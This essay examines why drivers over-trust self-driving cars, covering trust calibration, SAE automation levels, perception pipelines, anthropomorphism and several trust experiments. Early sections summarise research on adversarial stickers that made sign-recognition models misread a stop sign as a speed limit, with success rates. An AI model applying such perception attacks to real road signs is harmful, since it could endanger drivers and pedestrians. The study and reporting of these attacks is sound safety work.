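# Over-trust in self-driving cars and the ways their perception is fooled

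## Trust, driving automation and learned perception

Over-trust in a self-driving car means trusting it to do more than it can in the current situation. This matters because most cars that steer themselves still need a person to watch the road, and a person who thinks the car understands the road as a human driver would may stop watching. The subject draws on psychology to explain how people come to rely on machines, and on computer vision to explain how software identifies objects, lanes and signs in camera images.

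Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. A person still reads the sign correctly, but a sign-recognition model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph from a stationary test and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car.

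The researchers had built that model themselves, and they filmed the signs with a smartphone and cropped each image by hand before the model classified it. No car used the results to steer or brake. With a looser, partly random crop, the share of images classified as the speed limit sign fell to about 70 percent. Still, the model classified every unaltered stop sign in the test correctly, so someone who saw only those results would have had decent grounds for trusting it.

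### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Someone whose car steers itself at 70 mph is physically vulnerable and cannot inspect the software. In their account, trust guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand fully.

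Reliance is what a person does, such as looking away from the road. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Factors other than trust also affect reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. A driver who reads her phone while the car steers is relying on the car, but this alone does not show how much she trusts it, because the message may have been urgent.

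Some researchers accept behaviour as a stand-in for trust. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, speak of over-trust when a person seemingly trusts, "or at least uses", a system beyond its capabilities, though they concede that habit can produce the same behaviour. This approach is practical because, after a crash, investigators can often reconstruct what a driver did, but much less often what he believed. However, it makes every careless act look like a mistaken belief about the machine. Carelessness and mistaken belief probably call for different remedies, so Lee and See's separation of trust from behaviour is safer.

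Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability along one axis and trust along the other. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. Above the diagonal lies over-trust. Below it lies under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust. (Nobody has a unit that measures both trust and capability, so the diagonal is a way of thinking more than a measurement.)

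A driver's trust can also match the car's capability on average but be wrong in nearly every situation. Lee and See call how finely trust follows differences in capability its resolution. A driver with poor resolution trusts the car about equally on a dry motorway and in roadworks at night, though the car may be far better at one than the other. They call how closely trust is tied to a particular function its specificity. A thousand miles of good lane-keeping are evidence that the car can keep its lane, but very little evidence that it will brake for a parked fire engine.

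In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. When hazards are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the alarm is seldom wrong. Suppose a hazard is present in one moment out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every hazard but also sounds in 1 percent of the harmless moments. People will hear about ten false alarms for each true one, and many will switch the alarm off.

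According to Lee and See, over-trust may lead to misuse of automation, and under-trust to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. In cars, too, lower trust is not in itself an improvement, because some drivers keep control where the automation could have driven more safely, as Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The More You Know*.

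Parasuraman and Riley used a further category, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Driver assistance is open to this criticism because the driver's remaining task is to watch the machine drive.

### Who watches the road and who acts

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for over-trust because the human's duties change sharply between them.

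| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE's name | Partial driving automation | Conditional driving automation | High driving automation |
| Who steers and controls speed | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road | The human, constantly | The system | The system |
| Who acts when the system cannot cope | The human, unprompted | The human, on request | The system |
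| Example | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control | Traffic jam chauffeur | Local driverless taxi |

According to the chart for general readers in SAE Update (2022), the person in the driver's seat at Level 2 is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The driver must still detect and respond to objects and events on the road, however smoothly the car follows its lane. SAE International also assigns roles by the design of the system rather than by what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

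SAE International reserves the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) groups Levels 1 and 2 as "advanced driver assistance systems" in its order on crash reporting, and people commonly do much the same. One advantage of NHTSA's name is that it doesn't suggest the car shares the job of watching the road.

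In Level 3, or conditional automation, the system monitors the road. The human may attend to something else but must take over on request. Kittelson's *Level 3 Automation Is Here* gives Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT as an example. Under the 2016 edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system was expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. This is vague, and the number matters because a car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres every second.

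A Level 4 car, or driverless car, must operate without that handover. If something fails, the system itself must bring the car to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) gives the example of a local driverless taxi, which may have no pedals or steering wheel.

A driving automation level describes a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 on the next street.

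The description of a feature also includes its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. The level and the domain vary independently, so a higher level does not prove wider ability. A driverless shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace is at Level 4, but it would be useless on a motorway where a Level 2 car works well.

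Trust is hard to calibrate at the edge of the system's operating domain. A Level 3 system must request a takeover when it can no longer operate. At Level 2, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to have the system on, and the table lists no duty for the system to check this. The driver therefore has to know the system's limits without having seen its design and without road signs that mark them.

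### From sensors to steering

A driving system repeats a chain of steps many times a second, starting with readings from its sensors. Cameras record light and colour, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Manufacturers use different combinations of these sensors.

Detection turns these data into a list of objects, such as a van ahead, a lane line on the left and a sign on the right. Each object has a position, a label and usually a score for how strongly the data support that label. Sensors and detection together make up the perception system.

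Tracking links the items from one moment to the next, which lets the software estimate how fast each one is moving and discard a label that appears in only a single frame. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take something like a majority vote over frames before acting. Success in one frame would therefore have proved little, so they measured the share of frames in which the stickers worked.

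The planning stage uses the list of tracked objects, often with a stored map and a forecast of where other road users will go, to select a path and speed. The control stage converts these into steering angle, braking and acceleration.

A car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, approaches a stop sign 60 metres ahead. If detection labels the sign correctly and tracking confirms it, the planner sets a stopping point. The braking required is the speed squared divided by twice the distance, or about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is a gentle stop. If detection outputs "speed limit 45" instead, the planner sets no stopping point, and the car can run the junction even if every later step works perfectly. The car may still stop if a map records the stop sign or tracking picks up a vehicle crossing in front. Whether a fooled sign classifier leads to a crash therefore depends on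 the rest of the chain.

Some developers now train one large network to turn camera images into a driving path, without clearly separated steps in between. This design has no explicit list of detected objects, but the path still depends on what the sensors recorded and what the network learned.

### Learning from examples

Engineers train a model to recognize stop signs from labeled images instead of writing a description of one. They collect images, attach the right label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model learns whatever pixel patterns separate one label from another in that collection, which may not be the shape and letters that a person would point to.

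The collection also determines which labels the model can output. The US road-sign collection used in the stop-sign experiment had 47 kinds of sign, some with few examples, so Eykholt and colleagues kept the 17 most common. A classifier with 17 labels returns one of them for any image, even if the image shows another kind of sign or no sign at all.

Developers usually report how such a model performs as average accuracy on images that they held back from training. That average is dominated by common cases. If a fraction *p* of the images is unusual, then

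accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (accuracy on common images) + *p* × (accuracy on unusual images).

Suppose one image in a thousand is unusual, and a model is right on 99 percent of the common images and none of the unusual ones. Its average accuracy is 98.9 percent. If it also got every unusual image right, its average would be 99.0 percent. That difference would be easy to miss in a results table, but it could matter a great deal on the road. A real test may not show even that difference, because the images held back for testing usually come from the same collection as the training images and may contain no unusual cases.

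Eykholt and colleagues trained the second model in the experiment on German signs with US stop signs swapped in. It correctly classified 99.4 percent of their own 181 stop-sign images, but when a stop sign carried stickers designed to fool the model, it classified the sign as an 80 speed limit in 80 percent of the stationary positions. Such errors are also hard to detect from the models' scores. From 15 feet, straight on, the first model gave the stickered sign 0.79 for "speed limit 45" and 0.05 for "stop".

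These were small research models, and a carmaker has far more data and can test rare scenes on purpose. But a car's average accuracy doesn't measure how much these advantages improve its performance on unusual inputs.

### Three sources of error

Perception errors have different causes, and evidence about one cause does not carry over to another.

In deliberate manipulation, somebody designs the input to cause the error, typically by searching for a change that shifts the model's output but that a person would barely notice. The attacker doesn't need to touch the car; Eykholt and colleagues assumed one who could alter only objects along the road. Besides signs, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists as targets vehicle detection, lidar perception, lane detection, the prediction of other vehicles' paths and the car's estimate of its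 own position. The evidence for such attacks comes mainly from tests, and the deaths that crash investigators have examined involved ordinary scenes with no attacker.

The training examples include few or no unusual but innocent scenes, such as a lorry on its side, a man carrying a stop sign across the street, or a sign with real graffiti on it. In these cases the sensors work and the picture is clear. Real graffiti differs in intent from the stickers in the experiment, which the researchers made to look like vandalism so that nobody would be suspicious.

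Sensing is degraded when low sun, fog or mud on the lens removes information from the data before any model processes it. More training can only partly make up for this loss, and a second kind of sensor may help more. Real cases can be hard to classify. Ullrich and colleagues write that a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016 probably happened because the cameras did not distinguish the white side of a trailer from the sky. That could count as an unusual scene, poor contrast, or some of each.

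Glare that blinds the car's camera often dazzles the driver too, which is at least a hint to take more care. Drivers get no such hint from a sign with stickers on it or an overturned lorry, because they recognise it at a glance and have little reason to suspect that the car's software has failed to.

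## Why a machine that drives is taken for a competent agent

A driver whose car has stopped at every stop sign for a month will expect it to stop at the next one, even if that one has stickers on it. Her expectation rests on an inference that people make about each other every day:

1. The car handles many situations as a skilled driver would.
2. A driver who handles those situations also handles nearby ones.
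3. So the car will handle the nearby ones too.

Step 2 is a good rule for people. A driving examiner uses it when she watches a candidate for less than an hour and then passes him to drive on any road in the country. This works because the candidate sees roughly as she does. If he stops at a clean stop sign, he will also stop at one that is faded or partly hidden by a branch, because he recognises the same word and shape. She also knows when to doubt him, such as on ice or late at night, because she has the same weaknesses.

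The rule fails for a model that reaches the right label using other features. Mitchell (2021) calls this "shortcut learning" in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. If nearly every large red patch in a set of road images were a stop sign, a model could score well by responding to redness. It would look just as competent on ordinary signs as a model that used the letters.

"Nearby" can therefore mean either that two scenes look alike to a person or that they produce similar values inside a model. Step 3 holds only if scenes that look alike to a person always produce similar values inside the model. The stickered stop sign is a counterexample, because the model did not group it with clean stop signs as a person would.

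A carmaker can make step 2 true of more scenes by adding graffiti and overturned lorries to the training images. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether more data and more network layers would produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. Either way, the driver needs to know which unusual scenes her car can handle, and she can't learn this from a month of ordinary driving.

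Mitchell's paper also suggests why drivers rarely notice the gap. Making sense of a scene is effortless for people and very hard for machines, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Recognising a lorry on its side is so easy for a driver that she may not think of it as an ability the car could lack. She is more likely to doubt the car at a merge, because she finds merging difficult herself.

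### Attributing a mind

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) may help explain why people would apply to a car a rule they learned from other people. It offers a theory of when people attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to things that are not human, and it names three psychological causes. "Elicited agent knowledge" is what people know about humans, which they apply to a thing when something about it brings humans to mind. "Effectance motivation" is the wish to understand and predict what other agents do. "Sociality motivation" is the desire for company.

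Elicited knowledge fits the driving case fairly well. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, lists a humanlike body, voice and gestures among the triggers. A self-driving car has no humanlike body, but it keeps to its lane and waits at red lights, which only people did for most of the history of motoring. If humanlike behaviour is enough of a trigger, the car provides it on every uneventful mile.

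Effectance is a less convincing explanation. According to the same article, people are more inclined to anthropomorphise an agent when they are anxious about what it will do and when predicting it matters to them. Someone in a car that steers itself at 70 mph has good reason to want to predict its behaviour. But this motive should be strongest when the car is new or erratic and weaken as its behaviour becomes routine, so it does not easily explain why drivers relax after months of use.

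Sociality is the least useful explanation here. It implies that lonely drivers will see more of a mind in their cars, which may be true, but that does little to explain why they would look away from the road.

Attributing a mind to an object may be more than a manner of speaking. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* describes brain research in which thinking about objects activated the same regions as inferring other people's mental states. This is weak evidence that people believe objects have minds, though, because someone can swear at a printer without believing it has one.

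A driver could credit the car with a mind and still think it drives badly, so the link from mind to competence needs its own explanation. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) argue in *The Mind in the Machine* that people associate successful action with awareness, foresight and planning, so a machine that seems to have these will also seem better at its job. They compare this to a passenger in rush-hour traffic, who would rather have a mindful cab driver than a mindless one. In their simulator, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a voice.

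The cab comparison only ranks one human driver against another. People trust a pocket calculator over a thoughtful friend to do long division, partly because the calculator has no mind to wander. Nor do people trust drunk or learner drivers just because they have minds. Whether seeming to have a mind makes a machine more trusted probably depends on whether people think the task needs judgement, and most people think driving does.

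### Predicting the car by its goals

Daniel Dennett argues that a person can predict a machine's behavior by treating it as rational, without believing that it has a mind. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three "stances" a person can take to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, she uses its physical state and the laws of nature, as when she predicts that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, she assumes that each part will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, she treats it as having information and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever is most rational given both.

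Dennett's example is a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict from its program. An opponent does best to work out the computer's best move and expect it to play that move. Whether the computer "really" has beliefs makes no difference to this prediction, and Dennett calls the choice of stance pragmatic. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends the point to any system predictable in this way, "whatever its innards".

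A driver takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance when she predicts that the car will leave room for a cyclist because it has seen him and wants to. Such predictions are usually right, and she usually has no better method. But the stance assumes that the car's design is optimal, so its predictions are, in Dennett's words, "vulnerable to design weaknesses and lapses", such as the weakness that an altered stop sign exploits.

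Driving is also a harder case than chess. A chess program receives the complete position, so an opponent can safely assume it knows where the pieces are. A car has to work out its position and surroundings from sensor data. A driver who can see a stop sign assumes the car knows it is there, because anyone with working eyes would. Her reasoning about what a rational driver would do next may be faultless, but it starts from a mistaken assumption about what information the car has.

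Dennett also observes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first revise their view of what he knew (he must not have heard) and only later question his rationality. A driver whose car brakes for a shadow may likewise conclude that it "thought it saw something" and trust its driving as much as before.

She could take a rough design stance instead. She cannot follow the network's calculations, but she can learn that engineers designed the feature for motorways and that it responds poorly to stationary vehicles. She would then make fewer predictions about the car, but they would be more accurate where the intentional stance fails.

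### Names that assume the answer

The computer scientist Drew McDermott blamed his own profession for some of this. In a 1976 paper, which Mitchell quotes, he complained that researchers assumed what they had to prove by giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He thought a researcher should call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands anything. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

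"Perception system", "recognise" and "decide" are wishful mnemonics when engineers apply them to driving software, because they name abilities the software may not have. If arbitrary labels replace these terms, "The car saw the sign and decided to stop" becomes "G0034 returned label 7 with a score of 0.79, and G0035 set a braking rate". A reader of the second version is more likely to ask what else returns label 7.

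Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and the media, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if experts mean them only as shorthand. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she says that saying a program "reads" makes it natural to believe that it does something close to human reading. She regards thinking by analogy as central to intelligence, and "over attributing" abilities to AI as one way such thinking goes wrong.

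McDermott was writing about programmers, who read the names in their code all day, but drivers never see those names. His complaint can explain over-trust on the road only if the words reach drivers through advertisements, news reports or the car's display, and change what drivers expect. His argument doesn't establish either condition, though both can be tested.

### Reliance without a mind

A rival explanation is that people stop checking any device that has rarely failed, whether or not they attribute a mind to it. Almost nobody inspects a lift's cable, though nobody thinks the lift understands the building. Similarly, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not question faulty navigation equipment until the ship ran aground, even though there is little about a position display to anthropomorphise.

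The arithmetic of rare failure is enough to mislead a sensible person. Suppose that a car needs rescuing by its driver once in 10,000 trips. The chance that a driver sees no such failure in 1,000 trips, or about two years of commuting, is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

If a self-driving car failed once in 10,000 trips, nine in ten drivers making two trips a day would go two years without a failure, and would learn that watching the road never makes any difference. Yet a million such drivers would together meet about 200 failures a day. Drivers cannot tell from their own experience whether a car fails once in 10,000 trips or once in a million, though this difference would determine whether it is safe to look away.

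A column in Communications of the ACM defines over-trust in robots as misunderstanding a risk by underestimating the loss if the machine errs, the chance that it will err, or both. The commuter knows that a crash at speed could kill her, but she underestimates the chance that the car will err.

Psychologists also describe a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that machines perform almost without error. Unlike trust learned from experience, this expectation can be present on the first drive. It comes with all-or-nothing thinking, so a single visible mistake can destroy trust that a human colleague would have kept. Research on "algorithm aversion", people's rejection of software that could help them, is consistent with this, and the title of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey states that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err".

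Automation bias is a narrower idea, which the column describes as a tendency to defer to automated technology when presented with conflicting information. A driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead and waits for the car to brake may be showing this bias, but a driver who is reading her phone is not, because she has seen nothing that conflicts with what the car is doing. Both may hit the lorry, but better judgement about what was on the road would have helped only the driver who was looking at it.

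The same column reports an experiment that does not fit well with the explanation that people over-trust machines because they rarely fail. A robot guided people to a meeting room, and in some conditions it made obvious mistakes on the way. Smoke then set off the fire alarms, and the robot directed people away from the route they had come in by, contrary to a standard exit sign. 95 percent either followed the robot or stood beside it. Some followed it even after a staff member had told them that it was "broken again".

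If people's trust depended only on the failures they had seen, those who had just watched the robot go wrong should have walked to the exit they knew. But the 95 percent counts both people who followed the robot and people who stood next to it, and a few minutes in a smoky corridor are a poor model of a daily commute. The participants' explanations are more revealing. Most said afterwards either that the robot was better informed than they were or that nobody would or could have programmed it to misdirect them. The first reason sounds like anthropomorphism. The second expresses confidence in the people who built the robot, which someone could also have in the makers of a lift.

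These accounts make different predictions.

| Account | What should raise trust or reliance | What should follow a visible error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of mind | A name, a voice or other humanlike features, with the driving unchanged | Excuses of the kind people make for each other |
| Inference from skill | Good driving in many ordinary scenes | Doubt about scenes that look similar to a person |
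| Rare failure | Uneventful miles, whatever the car looks or sounds like | More checking, which fades as uneventful miles build up again |
| Perfect automation schema | Knowing that it is a machine, even before the first drive | A collapse of trust |
| Automation bias | A machine's output that contradicts what the person sees | Continued deference, at least for some people |

The timing of over-trust should help to separate these explanations. If drivers trust the car too much because it has a voice or a name, the effect should appear on the first drive. If they do so because it rarely fails, new owners should watch the road and experienced ones should not. If they infer competence from the skill they have seen, they should also expect the car to cope with scenes they have never seen it handle, wherever they would find coping easy themselves.

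More than one explanation could apply to the same driver. She may credit the car with skill in the first week and stop checking by the third month. The remedies would differ, however. Removing the car's human name, for example, would not reduce complacency that comes from two years without a failure.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers would reject much of this discussion because they think nobody can rationally trust a machine to any degree. Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* ties trust to the other party's goodwill and distinguishes it from mere reliance. Her example is Kant's neighbours, who timed their day by his regular walks. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

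Mark Ryan applied this reasoning to AI in a 2020 paper, arguing that AI is something to rely on, not to trust. Dorsch and Deroy summarise the requirements that philosophers on this side have proposed in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025). A trusted party must respond to reasons, act with the truster's goodwill in mind, treat the truster's interests as its own, or be emotionally sensitive to moral values. They write that today's machines come nowhere near meeting any of these requirements. Some philosophers conclude that people should instead trust the humans who develop and deploy the machine.

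Mark Coeckelbergh argues, by contrast, that people are social animals who live in trusting relationships before they reflect on them, and that this trust extends easily to machines. Lee and See's definition also allows trust in machines, since it does not require goodwill.

Part of the dispute is about words. When philosophers tell people merely to "rely" on machines, they mean counting on the machines' performance, which is close to what Lee and See call trust. Lee and See use "reliance" only for behaviour. A driver can also rely too much in the philosophers' sense. The lift passenger's attitude would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, even though it doesn't involve expecting goodwill from the machine.

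To decide when to watch the road, a driver needs to know how often her car fails at night in the rain, and she can learn that only from performance data. If she asks instead whether the car cares about her safety, the maker's good intentions may seem to answer her question. This is a practical reason to side with Ryan on vocabulary, whatever one thinks about the nature of trust.

Dorsch and Deroy tested whether calling AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" changes what people think of it. In June 2024 they recruited 617 people online, and 478 remained after exclusions for language, inattention and age. They randomly assigned 241 to read a short definition of "trustworthy AI" and 237 to read one of "reliable AI". Each participant then judged three written scenarios, about planning, parking and steering assistance, which differed between the groups only in those terms. Participants also answered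 eight general questions about automotive AI. All answers were on five-point scales.

The scenario ratings barely differed between the "trustworthy" and "reliable" groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Accountability averaged 3.47 and 3.53 respectively, blameworthiness 3.50 and 3.52, confidence in driving with the system 3.42 and 3.50, and confidence in learning to drive with it 3.52 and 3.59. The total score on the general questions did not differ significantly either.

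Two of the eight general questions did show an effect. People who had read about "trustworthy AI" agreed more that learning to use automotive AI would be easy (p = 0.048) and that such technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). Dorsch and Deroy had predicted neither result. A strict correction for testing eight questions would require a p-value below about 0.006, so only the result about caring would remain significant.

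Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that their study's wording could also explain that result. Their definition of trustworthy AI said that it "should care about ethical norms", so participants had read the word "care" before they agreed that AI cares. The participants also did not drive a car in the study.

The label made no detectable difference to whether people thought automotive AI competent in its area (p = 0.795), which is the finding most relevant to over-trust. This result doesn't support the idea that humanlike vocabulary makes a machine seem more able, and McDermott's complaint could explain drivers' behaviour only if that idea were true. However, the result comes from only one short text, and drivers may hear the same language for years.

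## Experiments on what makes people trust a self-driving car

It is hard to tell from cars on the road whether a voice affects owners' trust, because cars that talk may also drive better and attract buyers who already like technology. An experimenter can give a voice to only some participants' cars, keep the driving the same, and see whether trust differs. Researchers have done this with names, voices, spoken commentary and displays on the outside of the car.

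### A car called Iris

Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people, with an average age of 26, to one of three cars in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice. Both self-driving groups heard much the same script about the car's features and what was about to happen. The experimenter read it to the group with the nameless car, while the Iris group heard it in the car's recorded voice.

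After a drive of about six minutes, participants answered questions about the car. About six minutes into a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault, though one participant avoided it.

The researchers measured trust in two ways. Eight of the questions were about trust itself, such as how confident participants were that the car would drive the next course safely. The researchers also measured how calm participants stayed in the crash, reasoning that people who trust the car will be less alarmed. This measure combined the change in heart rate with students' ratings of how startled each person looked in the videos.

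| Group average | Ordinary car | Nameless self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, from the questions | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Trust, from calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Share of time looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The trust and blame scores are standardised, so zero is roughly the average of all participants.

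Overall trust, which combined the two measures, was higher for Iris than for the nameless car. The difference between the two averages was 0.48 times the typical spread of scores (*d* = 0.48), so the average person with Iris trusted the car more than about 68 percent of the people with the nameless one did.

The two self-driving groups differed more on calmness (*d* = 0.68) than on the direct questions about trust, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). A name and a voice may still affect stated trust. Stated trust was higher for Iris by about *d* = 0.3, and an experiment with about 33 people per group would miss a true difference of that size about three times in four.

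Calmness is also a doubtful measure of trust, because a pleasant voice may soothe people regardless of what they think of the car's driving. The two parts of the measure, heart rate and startle, were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.28).

Waytz and colleagues attribute the extra trust to people seeing a mind in the car, and their statistical analysis fits this. But to measure this, they asked people how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone could answer all four questions by judging how well the car drives. The result may therefore partly reflect that people trust a car they think is competent, whether or not they see a mind in it.

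The name and voice had no visible effect on reliance. Both self-driving groups looked away less than 3 percent of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. People may need something else to look at before one does. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers in a high-trust group spent longer watching videos unrelated to driving, while those in a low-trust group scanned the road more often. That comparison links trust to looking away, but links neither to a humanlike voice.

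General Motors paid for part of the research on Iris, and the paper presents extra trust mainly as a way to get people to use good technology. But Iris drove no better than the nameless car, so its name and voice were not evidence of its ability. They could bring a nervous driver's trust closer to the right level, but they could also raise a complacent driver's trust further above it.

### Who gets the blame

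People whose car was named Iris blamed the car and its makers less for the crash than people whose car had no name (*d* = 0.44). People similarly excuse a competent driver when someone else hits them. However, the car had done nothing wrong, so the result is weak evidence about whether drivers would also blame Iris less for running into a parked lorry.

Other humanlike features can increase blame. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and Lukas (2024) varied the front of a car in three studies and a pretest with 779 participants in total. Large headlights and a small grille made the car look baby-faced. This design made people hold the car less responsible for an accident if it had no self-driving ability, but more responsible if it was fully autonomous. The third study suggested that blame rose because people saw the baby-faced autonomous car as less capable and less well-meaning.

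A cue can therefore make a car seem more human without making it seem a better driver. Iris spoke in an adult voice and explained what was about to happen. An experiment with a childish or hesitant voice would help show whether people trusted Iris more because it seemed human or because it seemed competent.

### A commentary that was wrong

*Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?* (Andersen, Köslich and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people defer to a machine in everyday traffic as they had earlier to a robot in a smoke-filled building. At the University of Southern Denmark, the researchers put 73 people in a simulated self-driving car and told them they could take control at any time. The car drove through one intersection, slowed for a pedestrian, and then crossed a second intersection among five other self-driving cars.

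Most participants heard a computer voice explain what the car was doing and why. At the second intersection, the voice also said how many self-driving cars the car had detected, and for some participants the number was wrong.

| Announcement at the second intersection | Participants | Share who braked |
|---|---|---|
| None (silent throughout) | 15 | about 54% |
| Five cars, which was correct | 15 | about 20% |
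| Two cars | 16 | 12.5% |
| No cars | 27 | 74% |

The voice made no significant difference at the first intersection or at the pedestrian, where participants could feel or see the car slowing down. At the second intersection, where they could not, about half the participants braked without an explanation. A correct explanation kept most participants from braking, and so did an explanation that missed three of the five cars.

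Some participants had not noticed the error. Seven of the 16 who heard "two cars" realised that the number was wrong, and five of those seven still left the car in control. When the voice made the larger error of announcing no cars at all, 18 of 27 noticed and only two of those 18 did nothing. People tended to explain the smaller error away. One participant said, "It's a machine, it must know best", and another recalled that the car had been right about everything earlier. The first remark fits the perfect automation schema and the second fits the rare-failure account, though "earlier" meant within the past two minutes.

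It is less clear that the passive participants trusted the car too much. The simulated car crossed the intersection safely whatever the voice announced, and Andersen and colleagues say that braking suddenly in the middle could have been dangerous. One participant who didn't intervene said, "I trust the programming more than the voice". That would be sensible if the voice and the driving software were separate programs, but if both used the same list of detected objects, three missing cars should have alarmed him. Participants had no way to tell whether the two were separate.

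### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A study on a Swedish test track came much closer to a Level 2 driver's situation. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied 106 drivers in three experiments. In two of these, 76 drivers met an obstacle after half an hour of almost faultless automation, and 21 (28 percent) hit it while looking at it. With a sample this small, the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent.

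*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and reanalyses the data from those 76 drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo while a person in the back seat imitated the automation. The drivers were told to supervise the car continuously and to handle some situations themselves, such as objects in the lane. Those who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

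The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes it came over a crest, and an obstacle, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, became visible about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front then hid it. When that vehicle suddenly changed lanes, the driver had about three seconds, or 60 metres, to steer or brake. The car itself did neither and gave no warning.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds before the obstacle, so looking away then could explain at most one of the 21 crashes. Afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. About a third of them never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

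The timing of the drivers' reactions supports the same explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with drivers who reported low trust. Both groups typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. The high-trust drivers noticed something just as early but waited longer for the car to deal with it.

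Drivers who had to keep hold of the wheel crashed about as often (9 of 30) as those who did not have to (12 of 46).

Attention earlier in the drive did matter. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Believing the car would cope could have caused both the inattention and the late steering, since a driver who believes this has less reason to watch. Inattention could also have come first, leaving some drivers with a poor idea of what the car was responding to.

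All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. This doesn't establish that trust causes crashes, because the researchers asked about trust only after the event. Drivers who had just hit an inflatable car had reason to say they had trusted the automation, while those who had to swerve around it had just learned not to. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. They note that it agrees with a 2018 study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who tried to manipulate trust and found that high trust led to more collisions.

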